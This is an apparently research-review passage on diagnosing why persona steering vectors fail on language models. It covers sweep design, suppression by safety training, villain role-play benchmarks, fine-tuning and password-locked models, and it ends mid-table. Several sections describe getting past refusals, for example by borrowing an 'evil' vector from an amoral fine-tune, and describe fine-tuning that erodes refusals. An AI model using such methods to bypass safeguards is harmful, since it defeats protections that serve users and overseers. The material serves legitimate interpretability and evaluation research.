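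Explicit restarts are too rare to explain most failures. Only 7.4 percent of the Llama answers contained one, so even if each had lowered its answer's score by 100 points, the mean would have fallen by 7.4 points. But the rate rose to 31.7 percent when McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. A test prompt with a similar instruction could therefore hide much of a vector's effect. They steered toward topics, not character traits, and did not measure recovery without an explicit restart, which may be more common.

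Larger models may be harder to steer for other reasons. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into calling a caracara, which is a falcon, an owl. The usable range of steering strengths shrank as the models grew, and the largest ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. This is weak evidence about personas because the test used only a few factual questions and vectors built from a single pair of words. Feng and colleagues found the opposite trend in their dialogue benchmark, where steered answers won 78.4 percent of comparisons for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and 85.4 percent for the largest. Still, if a vector works on a small model but fails on a larger one from the same family, missing ability is an unlikely explanation.

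### Running and reporting a sweep

A sweep should vary layer and strength together. For a model with 28 layers, a reasonable start is layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, each with its own vector, at relative strengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Doubling the strength covers a wide range with few settings. With 20 prompts and two answers to each, the 30 settings need 1,200 answers. A second round tries every layer within two of the best one, at strengths between the last that gave coherent answers and the first that didn't. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, the grid is too small.

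The researcher should fix a coherence floor before looking at trait scores. Izawa and colleagues use 80, but no single number suits every model. The steered base-model text of Moskvoretskii and colleagues averaged only 56 to 72, so a floor of 80 would have ruled out most of it. Setting the floor about 10 points below the model's unsteered coherence is more practical. Suppose one layer gives these results:

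| Relative strength | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 9 |

If coherence must be at least 78, the best trait score is 37. Reporting 58 instead would ignore the damage to the text, while 14 would make a working vector look useless. Strengths between 0.2 and 0.4 also need testing, because the trait score may pass 50 at 0.3 while the text is still coherent.

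The researcher should then measure the winning setting again on new prompts, because the best of many settings tends to look better than it is. With 40 independent answers per setting and a standard deviation of 26.5 points, luck alone would add about 8.5 points to the best score among 30 settings that have no effect. The researcher should also test the unsteered model on the same new prompts, along with several random vectors applied at the winning layer and strength.

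Averages can also make two kinds of failure look like success. If half the answers are coherent but not evil (trait 0, coherence 100) and the other half are evil but incoherent (trait 100, coherence 30), the means are 50 and 65, yet no answer is both evil and coherent. The report should therefore include the share of answers that score at least 50 on both scales. A complete result might read: "The best trait score at a coherence of at least 78 was 35 (95 percent interval 30 to 40), at layer 20 and relative strength 0.2, on 100 new prompts. The unsteered score was 6, and 28 percent of steered answers scored at least 50 on both scales." Listing the layers and strengths tried lets readers judge how thorough the search was.

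## Checking whether training holds the trait back

A good steering vector, applied at the right layer and strength, can still fail because later training taught the model to avoid the trait. This failure looks the same as a missing ability if the trait score is the only measure.

### How suppression hides a trait

If a model refuses every question meant to bring out a trait, the researcher has no trait-expressing answers to average and can't compute a steering vector. The problem is harder to notice when the model refuses most of the questions but not all. The few answers that pass the filter may all come from the mildest questions, in which case the vector points toward a mild version of the trait.

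Refusals can also distort the final score. The judge used by Moskvoretskii and colleagues outputs "REFUSAL" instead of a number when the model clearly declines. Suppose 80 of 100 steered answers are refusals and the other 20 each score 90. The mean is 18 if refusals count as zero and 90 if the researcher drops them, so the refusal rate belongs in the results next to the mean of the remaining answers.

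A model can also suppress a trait without refusing, by drifting back to its usual manner partway through an answer. The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed in Llama-3.3-70B are the most visible form of this, and they seem to depend partly on mechanisms separate from those that respond to the steering. When the researchers switched off 26 internal features that differed between on-topic and off-topic answers during steering, the share of answers with a restart fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while the first attempts stayed about as far off topic as before. Switching off random features did not reduce restarts.

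When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction, the model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. The researchers tried only one training recipe, and it's unknown whether ordinary safety training similarly pulls a model away from cruelty or selfishness.

A model that refuses to play a manipulator may also be bad at manipulation, so a researcher who gets past the refusals may find only clumsy answers.

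### What separates suppression from inability

Training can suppress a trait only if the model can express it, so evidence of suppression has to include a case where the trait appears. The usual places to look are the base model, an earlier checkpoint, and the same model under a different elicitation method.

Success in a base model is weaker evidence that its instruct version can express a trait than success in the instruct model itself. If a base model writes convincing cruelty and its instruct version does not, pretraining supplied the ability and something later changed the behaviour. But the later training may have damaged the ability instead of suppressing it, since the two models have different parameters. If the instruct model succeeds with another prompt or vector, it still has the ability. Zeng and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b yields no usable contrast for "evil" but expresses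 the trait when given a direction estimated from a fine-tuned relative, so the failure was not due to inability.

If the base model fails too, suppression becomes less likely, although the unfamiliar prompt format could also have caused the failure. Developers sometimes mix instruction-style data into late pretraining, so an earlier checkpoint can be a better comparison than the final base model.

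### The case of "self-interested"

The "self-interested" vector of Feng and colleagues is a typical disputed failure. Its trait scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were 7.7, 12.6 and 20.8 at coefficients of 0, 1 and 2. Feng and colleagues say safety training actively prevents the model from taking on antisocial traits.

A low starting score can't be the obstacle, because "careless" started even lower and responded strongly. Attributing the failure to safety training is therefore reasonable as a guess. But the trait's definition is surprisingly mild: someone competitive, sceptical and direct, who puts personal goals first and values independence over conformity. It isn't obvious why safety training would block this but not carelessness. The score was also still rising at the highest coefficient, gaining 8.2 points in the second step compared with 4.9 in the first.

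Feng and colleagues are inconsistent about which traits safety training opposes. In one analysis, they say "careless" conflicts with safety training, and they take its high score on a second benchmark to show that steering can overcome that training. In another, they say the trait responds strongly because safety training does not target it directly. The explanation can't be proved wrong and predicts nothing if a trait counts as opposed by training when steering fails and as untargeted when steering works.

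Feng and colleagues also steered the model toward each trait at a coefficient of 1, gave it harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, and counted how often it complied. The unsteered model complied with 25.3 percent of requests. Steering toward "self-interested" raised this only to 25.9 percent, while "careless" raised it to 29.1 and "inventive" to 29.8. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model's safety training blocked both the personality change and the harm that would have followed. However, a vector that barely changes the answers will barely change compliance, whatever the reason for its weakness. Across all ten traits, the correlation between steering gain and the change in compliance is only about 0.4, and ten data points are too few to distinguish it from zero.

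Their own PersonalityBench result for "antagonistic", the same end of the agreeableness scale, makes the attribution harder to accept:

| | "Self-interested" | "Antagonistic" |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Questions | 20, written for this trait | About 90 situations, written for agreeableness |
| Judge and scale | GPT-4.1-mini, 0 to 100 | GPT-4o, 1 to 5 |
| Unsteered score | 7.7 | Not listed |
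| Best steered score | 20.8 | 4.75 |
| Score with a simple prompt | Not listed | 4.75 |

A score of 4.75 out of 5 would be about 94 when rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The simple prompt scored the same, although it only named the trait with a single adjective. Feng and colleagues present the antagonistic score as an example of steering producing behavior that prompts struggle to elicit, but their table contradicts this.

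So safety training does not generally stop instruct models from being disagreeable. It may still stop Qwen, whose training differs from Llama's. The word "antagonistic" may also prompt open rudeness, which is easy to write and easy for a judge to spot, while self-interest can be subtle. Without an unsteered score for Llama, we can't tell how much of the 4.75 came from steering.

The change of test alone could make a large difference. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that ask for a style, then applied them to summarising and writing emails. The traits were much weaker on the new tasks. Running both models on both sets of questions would show whether the gap between 20.8 and 4.75 comes from the model or the test.

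The other possible explanation is a poor vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared vectors extracted from activations with an activation shift trained on 400 instructions, across 18 models. On a scale where 0 is the unsteered model, the trained shift averaged 0.45 on traits and the best extracted vectors averaged 0.20. For writing in French, talking like a pirate and acting as a grumpy critic, the extracted vectors did no better than no steering, while the trained shift reached 0.19 to 0.43. Presumably no developer trains a model to avoid French, and 400 instructions are unlikely to teach it the language. An extracted vector can therefore fail completely on something the model is able to do and hasn't been trained to avoid.

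### The comparison that would support the attribution

The missing experiment is to steer Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, toward self-interest. This would require rewriting the questions as text for the model to continue and running a separate full sweep for each model.

Because the change of format could raise or lower every score, the experiment also needs a control trait that safety training has no reason to oppose, such as "nervous". With G for the best steering gain, the quantity of interest is

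D = (G_base − G_instruct) for self-interest − (G_base − G_instruct) for the control

Suppose the base model gains 50 points on self-interest and the instruct model gains 13, a gap of 37. On the control trait, "nervous", they gain 70 and 65, a gap of 5. D is then 37 − 5 = 32 points. If the change of format affects both traits about equally, it can explain only 5 of the 37 points. A D near zero would not support the claim that training holds the trait back.

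Applying the base model's vector to the instruct model would also help. If the instruct model became clearly self-interested, its own vector was the problem, perhaps because the answers used to compute it showed the trait only weakly. If the vector worked on the base model but failed on the instruct model, a change between the two models is blocking the trait or has moved it to another direction.

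A large D would show only that training after pretraining made the difference. Much of that training has little to do with safety. For example, thousands of polite example answers could make a model less selfish without anyone intending it. A researcher needs the checkpoints between training stages to separate the causes.

### What each stage of training does

OLMo-3-7B comes with checkpoints from different stages of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used them to measure steering gains after instruction tuning on example answers, after preference training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and after reinforcement learning.

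Instruction tuning lowered the gain only for "impolite", which the paper attributes to the courteous tone of the example answers. The gains for "evil", "sycophantic" and humour rose at that stage, and those for "evil" and "sycophantic" fell only after DPO. Reinforcement learning lowered the gains slightly further. A drop after instruction tuning therefore doesn't have to involve safety, since polite example answers alone can lower the gain for "impolite".

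They saw suppression concentrated at DPO both with vectors built afresh at each stage and with vectors carried over from pretraining. Using both kinds is a good check because they have different weaknesses. A carried-over vector can't get worse between stages, but the model's own direction for the trait might move away from it. A fresh vector follows any such move, but its quality depends on how readily the model wrote the examples. When both lose strength at the same stage, neither problem alone is likely to explain the loss.

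The cause of the rise in "evil" after instruction tuning is less clear. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain the rise for vectors extracted from the tuned model, but they give the same reason for vectors extracted from the base model, where it doesn't apply. The switch from continuing a story about Alex to answering in chat format seems a more likely cause. All three trained versions used the chat format, so the drop between instruction tuning and DPO is more trustworthy than any comparison with the base model.

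Even the earliest pretraining vectors steered the finished instruct model, although their cosine similarity with the vector from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that later training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. For their four traits, this is good evidence that training weakened the response to steering without erasing the trait. If Feng and colleagues are right, we would expect the same pattern for "self-interested", but we can't infer it from a different trait in a different model.

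The replication on Apertus-8B shows how easily the choice of coefficient can get mixed up with suppression. Pretraining vectors for "impolite" and "sycophantic" kept most of their effect on the instruct model, while "evil" vectors from all but the last part of pretraining became almost ineffective. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose new coefficients for the instruct model to keep its text coherent, and these changed in opposite directions:

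| Trait | Coefficient, late base checkpoints | Coefficient, instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sycophantic | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Impolite | 0.15 | 0.7 |

"Evil", the only trait that looked suppressed, was steered less strongly than before. "Impolite" received a push almost five times as strong, relative to the model's typical activations, and might also look suppressed at its old strength. The instruct model may have become incoherent sooner when steered toward evil, possibly because of training, but a gain at one coefficient can't show this. The problem is much smaller for OLMo-3-7B, since its coefficient for "evil" rose only from 0.5 to 0.55.

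### Models that play villains

Role-play tests for suppression without a steering vector, because writing fiction is a legitimate reason to portray cruelty. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models of the time play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons, flawed but good characters, egoists and villains. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. A judge model then listed everything out of character and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe).

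The score for one character was

S = 5 − 0.5 · D − 0.1 · D_max + 0.15 · T

where D is the sum of the ratings, D_max the worst single one and T the number of turns the character spoke. The averages were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which they think suppresses the behaviour that such roles require.

Scores drop most at the egoists, which fits the idea that selfishness is a particular problem. A lack of examples probably doesn't explain the drop, because egoists made up 27.5 percent of characters in the large collection of scenes from which the test was drawn, compared with 23.6 percent for paragons. Villains made up only 2.6 percent, yet they scored just slightly below egoists.

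Some individual models also fit the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score on flawed characters, 3.37, but scored only 2.56 on villains. General weakness at role-play can't account for that fall of 0.81, compared with an average fall of 0.52. But Yi and colleagues had no measure of how much safety training each model received, and relied on the Claude models' reputation for strong alignment.

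The effect is modest. These models play villains somewhat less well than they play heroes, and by the formula, the whole gap between paragons and villains is equivalent to about one extra minor lapse per character.

The results for single traits fit the suppression explanation less well. The average penalty differed little between negative traits (3.41), neutral ones (3.23) and positive ones (3.16). Among villains, "loyal" had a higher penalty (3.74, from only 23 cases) than "cruel" (3.33), although no safety training discourages loyalty. Some very unpleasant characters had low penalties. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully of *Trainspotting*, had only 1.29, while Roger of Conté, a deceitful schemer from a fantasy novel, had 3.84.

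Violence is at least as plausible a target of safety training as scheming, so the contrast suggests that some of the difficulty is a lack of skill. In one published scene, two cunning rulers are supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 has them trade insults and physical threats. This could be because safety training penalises deceptive language more than aggression, as Yi and colleagues suggest, but a model that can't write subtle manipulation would also fall back on open hostility. GLM-4.6 handled the scene better, with 8 points deducted compared with Claude's 16. It also had the best average across all four moral levels, so it may simply be the better actor.

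Letting models reason before they answered didn't help. In the seven models that could run with or without reasoning, the villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it. If the problem were a lack of planning, we would expect reasoning to help somewhat, so this result counts slightly against the skill explanation. But reasoning may also have given the models more opportunity to become cautious, or the models may have planned the scenes badly.

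Yi and colleagues tested no base models and no versions with the safety training removed, so their results can't show whether a model lacks the skill or training suppresses it. Comparing two roles within one model would help. Playing a heroic spy who lies to save a city takes much the same skill as playing a villain who lies to take it over. If a model plays the spy convincingly and the villain crudely, in scenes matched for length and complexity, suppression is the better explanation. If both deceptions are crude, the model probably lacks the skill, at least with that prompt.

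## Testing whether the model can express the trait by other means

A model that doesn't respond to a good vector may still express the trait in response to other methods, such as prompting for it or fine-tuning on examples of it. Success with a plain prompt is convincing evidence of ability because the prompt gives the model almost no help, but a prompt can fail for many reasons besides missing ability. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples fails much less often, but a success may only mean that the model learned the trait from the examples.

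In the table, success means that the mean trait score is above the chosen threshold and coherence is acceptable. For the best of many samples, success means at least one good answer.

| Test | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | The model has the ability | Very little, since the model may have refused or misread the instruction |
| Examples in the prompt | The model has the ability, unless it copied the examples | A misread trait name is no longer a likely cause |
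| Best of many samples | The model can produce the trait occasionally | The trait is rare under that prompt |
| Optimised vector | The model probably has the ability, if few examples were enough and the effect carries over to new topics | Training found no fixed push that produces the trait |
| Vector from another checkpoint | The model very likely has the ability, and its own vector was the problem | The two checkpoints may represent the trait differently |
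| Light fine-tuning | The model had the ability or has just learned it | The ability is probably missing, if the same training works for other traits |

### Prompts and worked examples

A researcher who built the vector from the model's own answers has already run the first test. Suppose the answers to the trait-eliciting prompt averaged 75 for humour with good coherence, and human readers agreed they were funny. The model then has no capability limit for humour, whatever happened when the researcher added the vector. The average has to include the answers the filter removed, because the filter keeps only successes.

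Passing a screen for building trait vectors is much weaker evidence. For each of 240 character traits, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) collected 2,400 answers under prompts that encouraged the trait and 2,400 under prompts that discouraged it. A trait qualified if at least ten pairs differed by at least 50 points. These were presumably pairs of answers, since each trait had only five pairs of system prompts. If so, a model could pass by showing the trait in 0.4 percent of its answers under the encouraging prompts. That may be enough to find a direction, but it doesn't show that the model can express the trait reliably.

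When a prompt fails, the first step is to reword it. A model that refuses to be "evil" may still write the lines of a cruel landlord in a novel. A prompt can also show the trait through examples instead of naming it, such as three replies from a curt shop assistant. But in the base-model experiments of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the two prompt formats with worked examples had lower pass rates than the plain character description.

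Varying the number of examples also helps, in addition to testing on unrelated topics to rule out copying. If one example works nearly as well as ten, the model probably only needed to be told what was wanted. A score that rises with every added example is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the trait from the prompt or just getting a clearer idea of the task.

### Steering and prompting on the same model

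Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B across their 50 behaviours. The prompt consisted of "You are", a description of the persona, and the question. The mean trait scores were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
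| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Bas and Novak revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *What Can We Actually Steer?*. These figures appear unchanged, but the new title drops the old one's contrast between latent traits and learned facts.

Bas and Novak used that contrast to explain the table. In their view, steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as Marie Curie's discovery of radium. But in the prompting column, the same model scores 89.1 on public figures when told whom to play, so it already has the knowledge, apart from any facts that the persona descriptions supplied. The failure therefore lies in the vector or in how Bas and Novak applied it.

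Bas and Novak may still be right that steering is bad at bringing out knowledge. When a prompt names Marie Curie, the model can attend to her name at every step and retrieve the relevant facts. A steering vector adds the same values to the model's activations whether the sentence is about radium or Warsaw. But their experiment can't establish a general limit, because they built each vector from five positive and five negative prompts and added it only at layer 15. They accept that trying several layers might improve results in the categories that did badly.

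Two of their other results count against the knowledge explanation. First, steering often did worse than the baseline at making the model write in capital letters, which takes no biographical knowledge. Second, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores in their sweep of coefficients, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. In the table, archetypes score far below personality traits, so the ranking may depend on which coefficients went into the averages.

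A better test would be to train a vector on answers about half of Curie's life, then ask the steered model about the other half. If it mentions radium although no training answer did, the vector has brought out knowledge the model already had.

The argument from prompting also depends on both columns coming from the same model. The text gives Llama 3.1 8B for both, but one chart's caption gives LLaMA-2-70b as the prompting baseline. The caption is probably wrong, since the text describes the setup in more than one place. If the caption were correct, the high prompting scores would show only that a much larger model knows about Marie Curie.

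The small leads for steering in the first two rows aren't clear successes either. Steered answers were less coherent and averaged only 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, one of which was a GPT model. The judge treated refusals as missing, so the 69.4 for prompted misalignment covers only the questions the model did not refuse. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, but not for measuring how often the model behaves this way.

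Prompting can also fail to elicit a trait. Steering toward hallucination scored over 60 points higher than prompting for it. Some of this gap may reflect damage to the text, but inferring a capability limit from a failed prompt alone would still be risky.

### Sampling many answers

If the average answer doesn't show the trait, a few answers still might. Suppose each answer succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n answers is

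1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent in 100 answers and 95 percent in 300. A researcher who finds no successes in 300 answers can therefore be fairly confident that the success rate under that prompt is below 1 percent.

The joke itself has to come from the model, because picking the best of 300 answers adds very little information. The choice adds at most log₂ 300, or about 8 bits, which is less than it takes to specify two random letters.

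A judge that wrongly passes one bad answer in 200 has a 78 percent chance of passing at least one of 300 bad answers, so people need to read the answers it passes. If 2 percent of the answers really do succeed, the model still doesn't meet the definition of capability, which requires a good average, but it is unlikely to lack the skill completely. The successful answers can also be used to build a new vector.

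### Training a vector on examples

Changing the activation intervention can turn a failure into a success. *The Steerable Self* compares several interventions for the Big Five traits in small Llama instruct models. Adding an activation vector had the most consistent effect in both directions and raised the judge's mean scores by about 25 percent at the best layer. Steering along probe directions and removing a direction were unreliable.

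An optimised vector goes further. Instead of subtracting one set of activations from another, the researcher starts with a small vector and adjusts it until the steered model finds example answers likely. For questions x and answers y, the optimisation minimises

−Σ log p(y | x, v) + λ|v|²

The first term is large when the model assigns a low probability to the example answers. The second term penalises long vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

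The forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* applies this method to Qwen3-4B-Base. The experimenter trained one vector for each of the model's 36 layers, or three per layer in some runs, on 100 to 20,000 conversations from a public instruction-tuning dataset. This added 92,000 to 276,000 trained parameters to a model with four billion. With the vectors in place, the base model followed instructions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. With one set of vectors, it typically did this for six to eight exchanges before it started inventing further turns of the conversation. With the best sets, it came close to the instruct version of the model on a simple test, except that it was worse at ending its messages.

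Vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at ending messages than those trained on fewer, and they scored lower on the test. More examples should have helped if the model had been learning from them how to be an assistant. The result therefore fits the view that the examples mainly brought out behaviour the model had already learned in pretraining.

The comparison is imperfect because conversations later in the dataset had longer user messages and shorter replies, although shuffling the conversations made no significant difference. The vectors also had to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages, which may have used up some of their limited capacity. The evaluation used 25 short tasks and one judge, and the scores didn't always match the experimenter's impressions.

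The result is still a good example of how a model's default behaviour can be a poor guide to its ability. But it doesn't show that a vector could bring out every skill in the same way. Answering helpfully about the capital of France mostly takes the right format and manner, and a recent base model's training text probably contains many conversations with AI assistants.

An optimised vector can also cause behaviour that nobody wanted. When one vector was applied at three times its trained strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish. Researchers should therefore check any success by testing the vector on new topics and reading the answers themselves.

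A failed optimisation is informative only if the training worked. Two of the 11 runs produced gibberish. One of them had almost no penalty on length and started from much larger vectors, so its failure probably reflects poor settings. If the vector makes the training answers more likely but has no effect on new topics, it has memorised details of the examples. If it can't fit the training answers after several attempts with different settings, adding a fixed vector probably isn't enough to produce the trait in that model, though a prompt or a change to the weights might be.

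### Borrowing a vector from another checkpoint

When a model refuses to write any trait-expressing answers, a researcher can take the vector from a closely related model that will. Zeng and colleagues did this for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, using AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public variant fine-tuned to complete tasks even at the expense of honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 55.6 for evil under the evil prompt and 3.8 under the opposite prompt.

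Adding the resulting vector to the unmodified gpt-oss-20b produced a peak evil score of 61.6, at layer 14 and the highest coefficient tried. The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum possible for that mean, so most answers must have scored near 0 or near 100. Roughly three in five were thoroughly evil, and most of the others hardly showed the trait.

gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the remaining refusals, this reasoning started toward harmful content and then returned to the safety policy. We would expect the model to cite a policy if training suppresses the trait, but not if the model were unable to generate evil content.

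The vector could have transferred a tendency from the fine-tuned model, but hardly the content of the answers. It is a single direction that stays the same for every question, so it can't contain a plan for a neighbour's lost wallet. What the steered model wrote about the wallet had to come almost entirely from its own parameters.

The exact score is less certain because the audit's self-grading and lack of random-vector controls affect this result too. A random vector at that strength might also weaken the refusals, though it would be surprising if it made most answers evil.

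A vector borrowed from another model needs to come from one that shares a base model with the target. The internal dimensions of separately trained models don't correspond, so a direction that represents "evil" in one will generally represent nothing meaningful in the other. The vector should also work in the model it came from, because failure in both models shows only that the vector is poor.

### When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

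Fine-tuning can bring out anything that the weaker methods can, and it can also teach the model new abilities. If the training goes well, the trait score afterwards is therefore a rough upper bound on the original model's capability. For example, a model that still can't write a decent joke after training on a thousand good ones very likely couldn't write one before.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on data that shows sycophancy or hallucination. Trait expression rose from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. A researcher who saw only the low starting values, or a weak steering result, would have badly underestimated how strongly these models could be made to express the traits.

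The increase doesn't show that the original models had the ability. Tang and colleagues were studying the side effects of a training method, so they didn't need to test whether training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. They ran each setting once and don't give the number of training examples. The original models almost certainly had the ability to express these two traits, because agreeing with a user and making up a fact take no special skill. For humour or sustained deception, the same jump from 4 to 100 could mean the model had learned something new.

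Fine-tuning can also remove suppression unintentionally. Llama complied with 61 percent of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark after training on hallucination data, compared with 8 percent after training on sycophancy data. The corresponding rates were 72 and 20 percent for one Qwen model and 91 and 48 percent for the other. Tang and colleagues think the hallucination data eroded refusals by itself. A model that shows a trait after fine-tuning may therefore have already been capable of it, but refused to express it until the training happened to weaken its refusals.

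Preventative steering offers another check on a vector. The researcher adds the persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, the weights need to change less to fit the training data. At the highest coefficient, Llama's sycophancy after training was 27.9 percent, while its hallucination was still 94.6 percent. It seems that the sycophancy vector replaced most of the weight change the data would otherwise have caused, and that the hallucination vector replaced very little. The vector could also have interfered with learning in some other way, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

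Several comparisons help to tell whether fine-tuning revealed the trait or taught it.

The most useful test is to vary the amount of training data. Researchers can train separate copies of the model on 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 examples and score each on the same questions. If the model already has the capacity to express the trait, scores should rise with the first few examples and then level off, whereas a new skill should improve more gradually, mostly at the larger sizes.

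This curve needs controls because "early" has no fixed meaning. One control is a trait the model certainly has, such as curtness, which shows how few examples are enough to bring out an existing trait. Another is something the model can't do, such as writing in an invented dialect with its own vocabulary and word order. If 50 examples raise the score for curtness to 85, humour to 70 and the dialect to 5, humour behaves like an existing ability. If humour rises only at 1,000 examples, along with the dialect, the training probably taught the model to be funny. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can exactly match the difficulty of writing a joke to that of writing in an invented dialect.

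Training on unrelated data shows how much fine-tuning by itself changes the trait score. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuning on neutral medical data did not make the model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. So further training alone probably doesn't explain increases like those Tang and colleagues found.

The test should also differ from the training data in topic and format. If a model trained on jokes about cooking becomes funny about tax and bereavement, it has learned more than a set of cooking jokes. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) describes a training set that includes about half of a personality questionnaire, to teach the model a link between personality essays and test answers, with the other half kept for testing. This is better than testing on the training items, but both halves share a format and a way of phrasing statements.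 A model could do well on the second half by learning how a given personality answers questionnaires, without behaving any differently in conversation.

Training on jokes by professional comedians may teach the model new techniques. Training on the best of the model's own answers is less likely to do so, because the model has already produced every example. If this raises the average humour score from 20 to 60 on new topics, the model could already write such answers before training, but did so less often.

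Researchers can test the whole procedure on password-locked models, where the answer is known. They train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password and to act as if it lacked the ability otherwise, then fine-tune it on a small number of examples without the password. If the ability returns, the procedure can reveal this kind of hidden ability. Running the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the ability shows how much a model learns from the examples alone. However, password-locking is an artificially neat form of suppression, and the effects of ordinary safety training may be harder or easier to undo.

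Low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model, can shift instruct models of 4 to 32 billion parameters toward the high or low end of the Big Five traits. For most of these models, however, the evidence is a multiple-choice questionnaire, and the training explicitly teaches the model to describe itself as having the trait. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model for which judged free-text answers support the questionnaire results for all ten adapters. Its adapters still work at rank 1, the smallest possible. This suggests that a very simple change to the weights is enough to make a model more extraverted or more neurotic, as one would expect if the model could already write that way.

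A failure after fine-tuning is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the training recipe works on comparable traits. If the recipe succeeds for 19 of 20 traits the model is known to have, then by the earlier formula for failed searches, a failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 20. Poor examples or a badly chosen learning rate can make any single run fail, so it makes sense to check first that the model learned the training answers.

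### Comparing models of different sizes

Abilities that depend on skill tend to improve with model size, so a trait that fails in small models and works in larger ones may be beyond the small ones. The comparison needs a second trait that every size should manage. Suppose a researcher runs the full set of tests on four models from one family and keeps the best coherent trait score for each:

| Parameters | Humour | Curtness |
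|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 78 |
| 4 billion | 19 | 81 |
| 14 billion | 46 | 80 |
| 32 billion | 67 | 83 |

The curtness scores show that the methods work on the small models, so a general failure of the procedure can't explain their low humour scores. Since humour improves steadily with model size, a capability limit in the two smallest models is a good explanation. It would be stronger if people found that these models attempted jokes and got them wrong, rather than answering seriously.

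Steering alone makes model sizes much harder to compare, because each size needs its own coefficient and layer. Tang and colleagues had to guess the layers for their 14-billion-parameter model by scaling up those of the 7-billion one, and they warn that this may have affected its results. A prompt has no layer or strength to choose, so prompted scores are easier to compare across sizes, at least between instruct models that follow instructions reliably. Small models sometimes fail to follow instructions, which can look like an inability to show the trait.

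Existing evidence shows no consistent relationship between model size and steerability. Bas and Novak cite Soo and colleagues, who found that the effectiveness of one steering method did not change linearly with model size, and Miehling and colleagues, who found that larger models aren't necessarily easier to steer. Miehling and colleagues also found that models are often easier to steer in one direction than the other along the same dimension. Comparing models of different sizes only by steering them toward a trait could therefore give a different result from steering them away from it.

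In the 53-trait audit, steering failed on more of the generic traits in the larger model, but the two models also differ in family and training. Several traits that were steerable only in the smaller model were already strong in the larger one without steering, so the failure to steer them there isn't evidence of a capability limit.

If steering works in a small model but fails in a larger one from the same family, prompting the larger model and briefly fine-tuning it would usually be enough to check whether it can express the trait.

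## A worked diagnosis: humour in two base models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering OLMo-3-7B during pretraining had little effect on humour. In the finished base model, the humour vector raised the humour score by 5.3 points, while the "evil" and "impolite" vectors raised their trait scores by 16.5 and 38.1. They think the model was still acquiring the pragmatic competence that humour requires, which would mean steering failed because the ability was missing. Their results are detailed enough to compare this explanation with the others.

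### Four traits across pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona vectors first appear in pretraining and whether they persist through later training. They used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, spanning 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different mix of text, spanning 210 billion to 15 trillion. At each checkpoint, they filtered 100 continuations per trait as usual, built a vector from the ones that passed, and steered the same checkpoint with it.

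The steering gains at nine of the OLMo checkpoints were:

| Training tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion | – | – | – | – |
| 12.6 billion | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | – |
| 21.0 billion | 8.7 | 8.8 | 13.6 | 1.2 |
| 29.4 billion | 20.4 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| 415 billion | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
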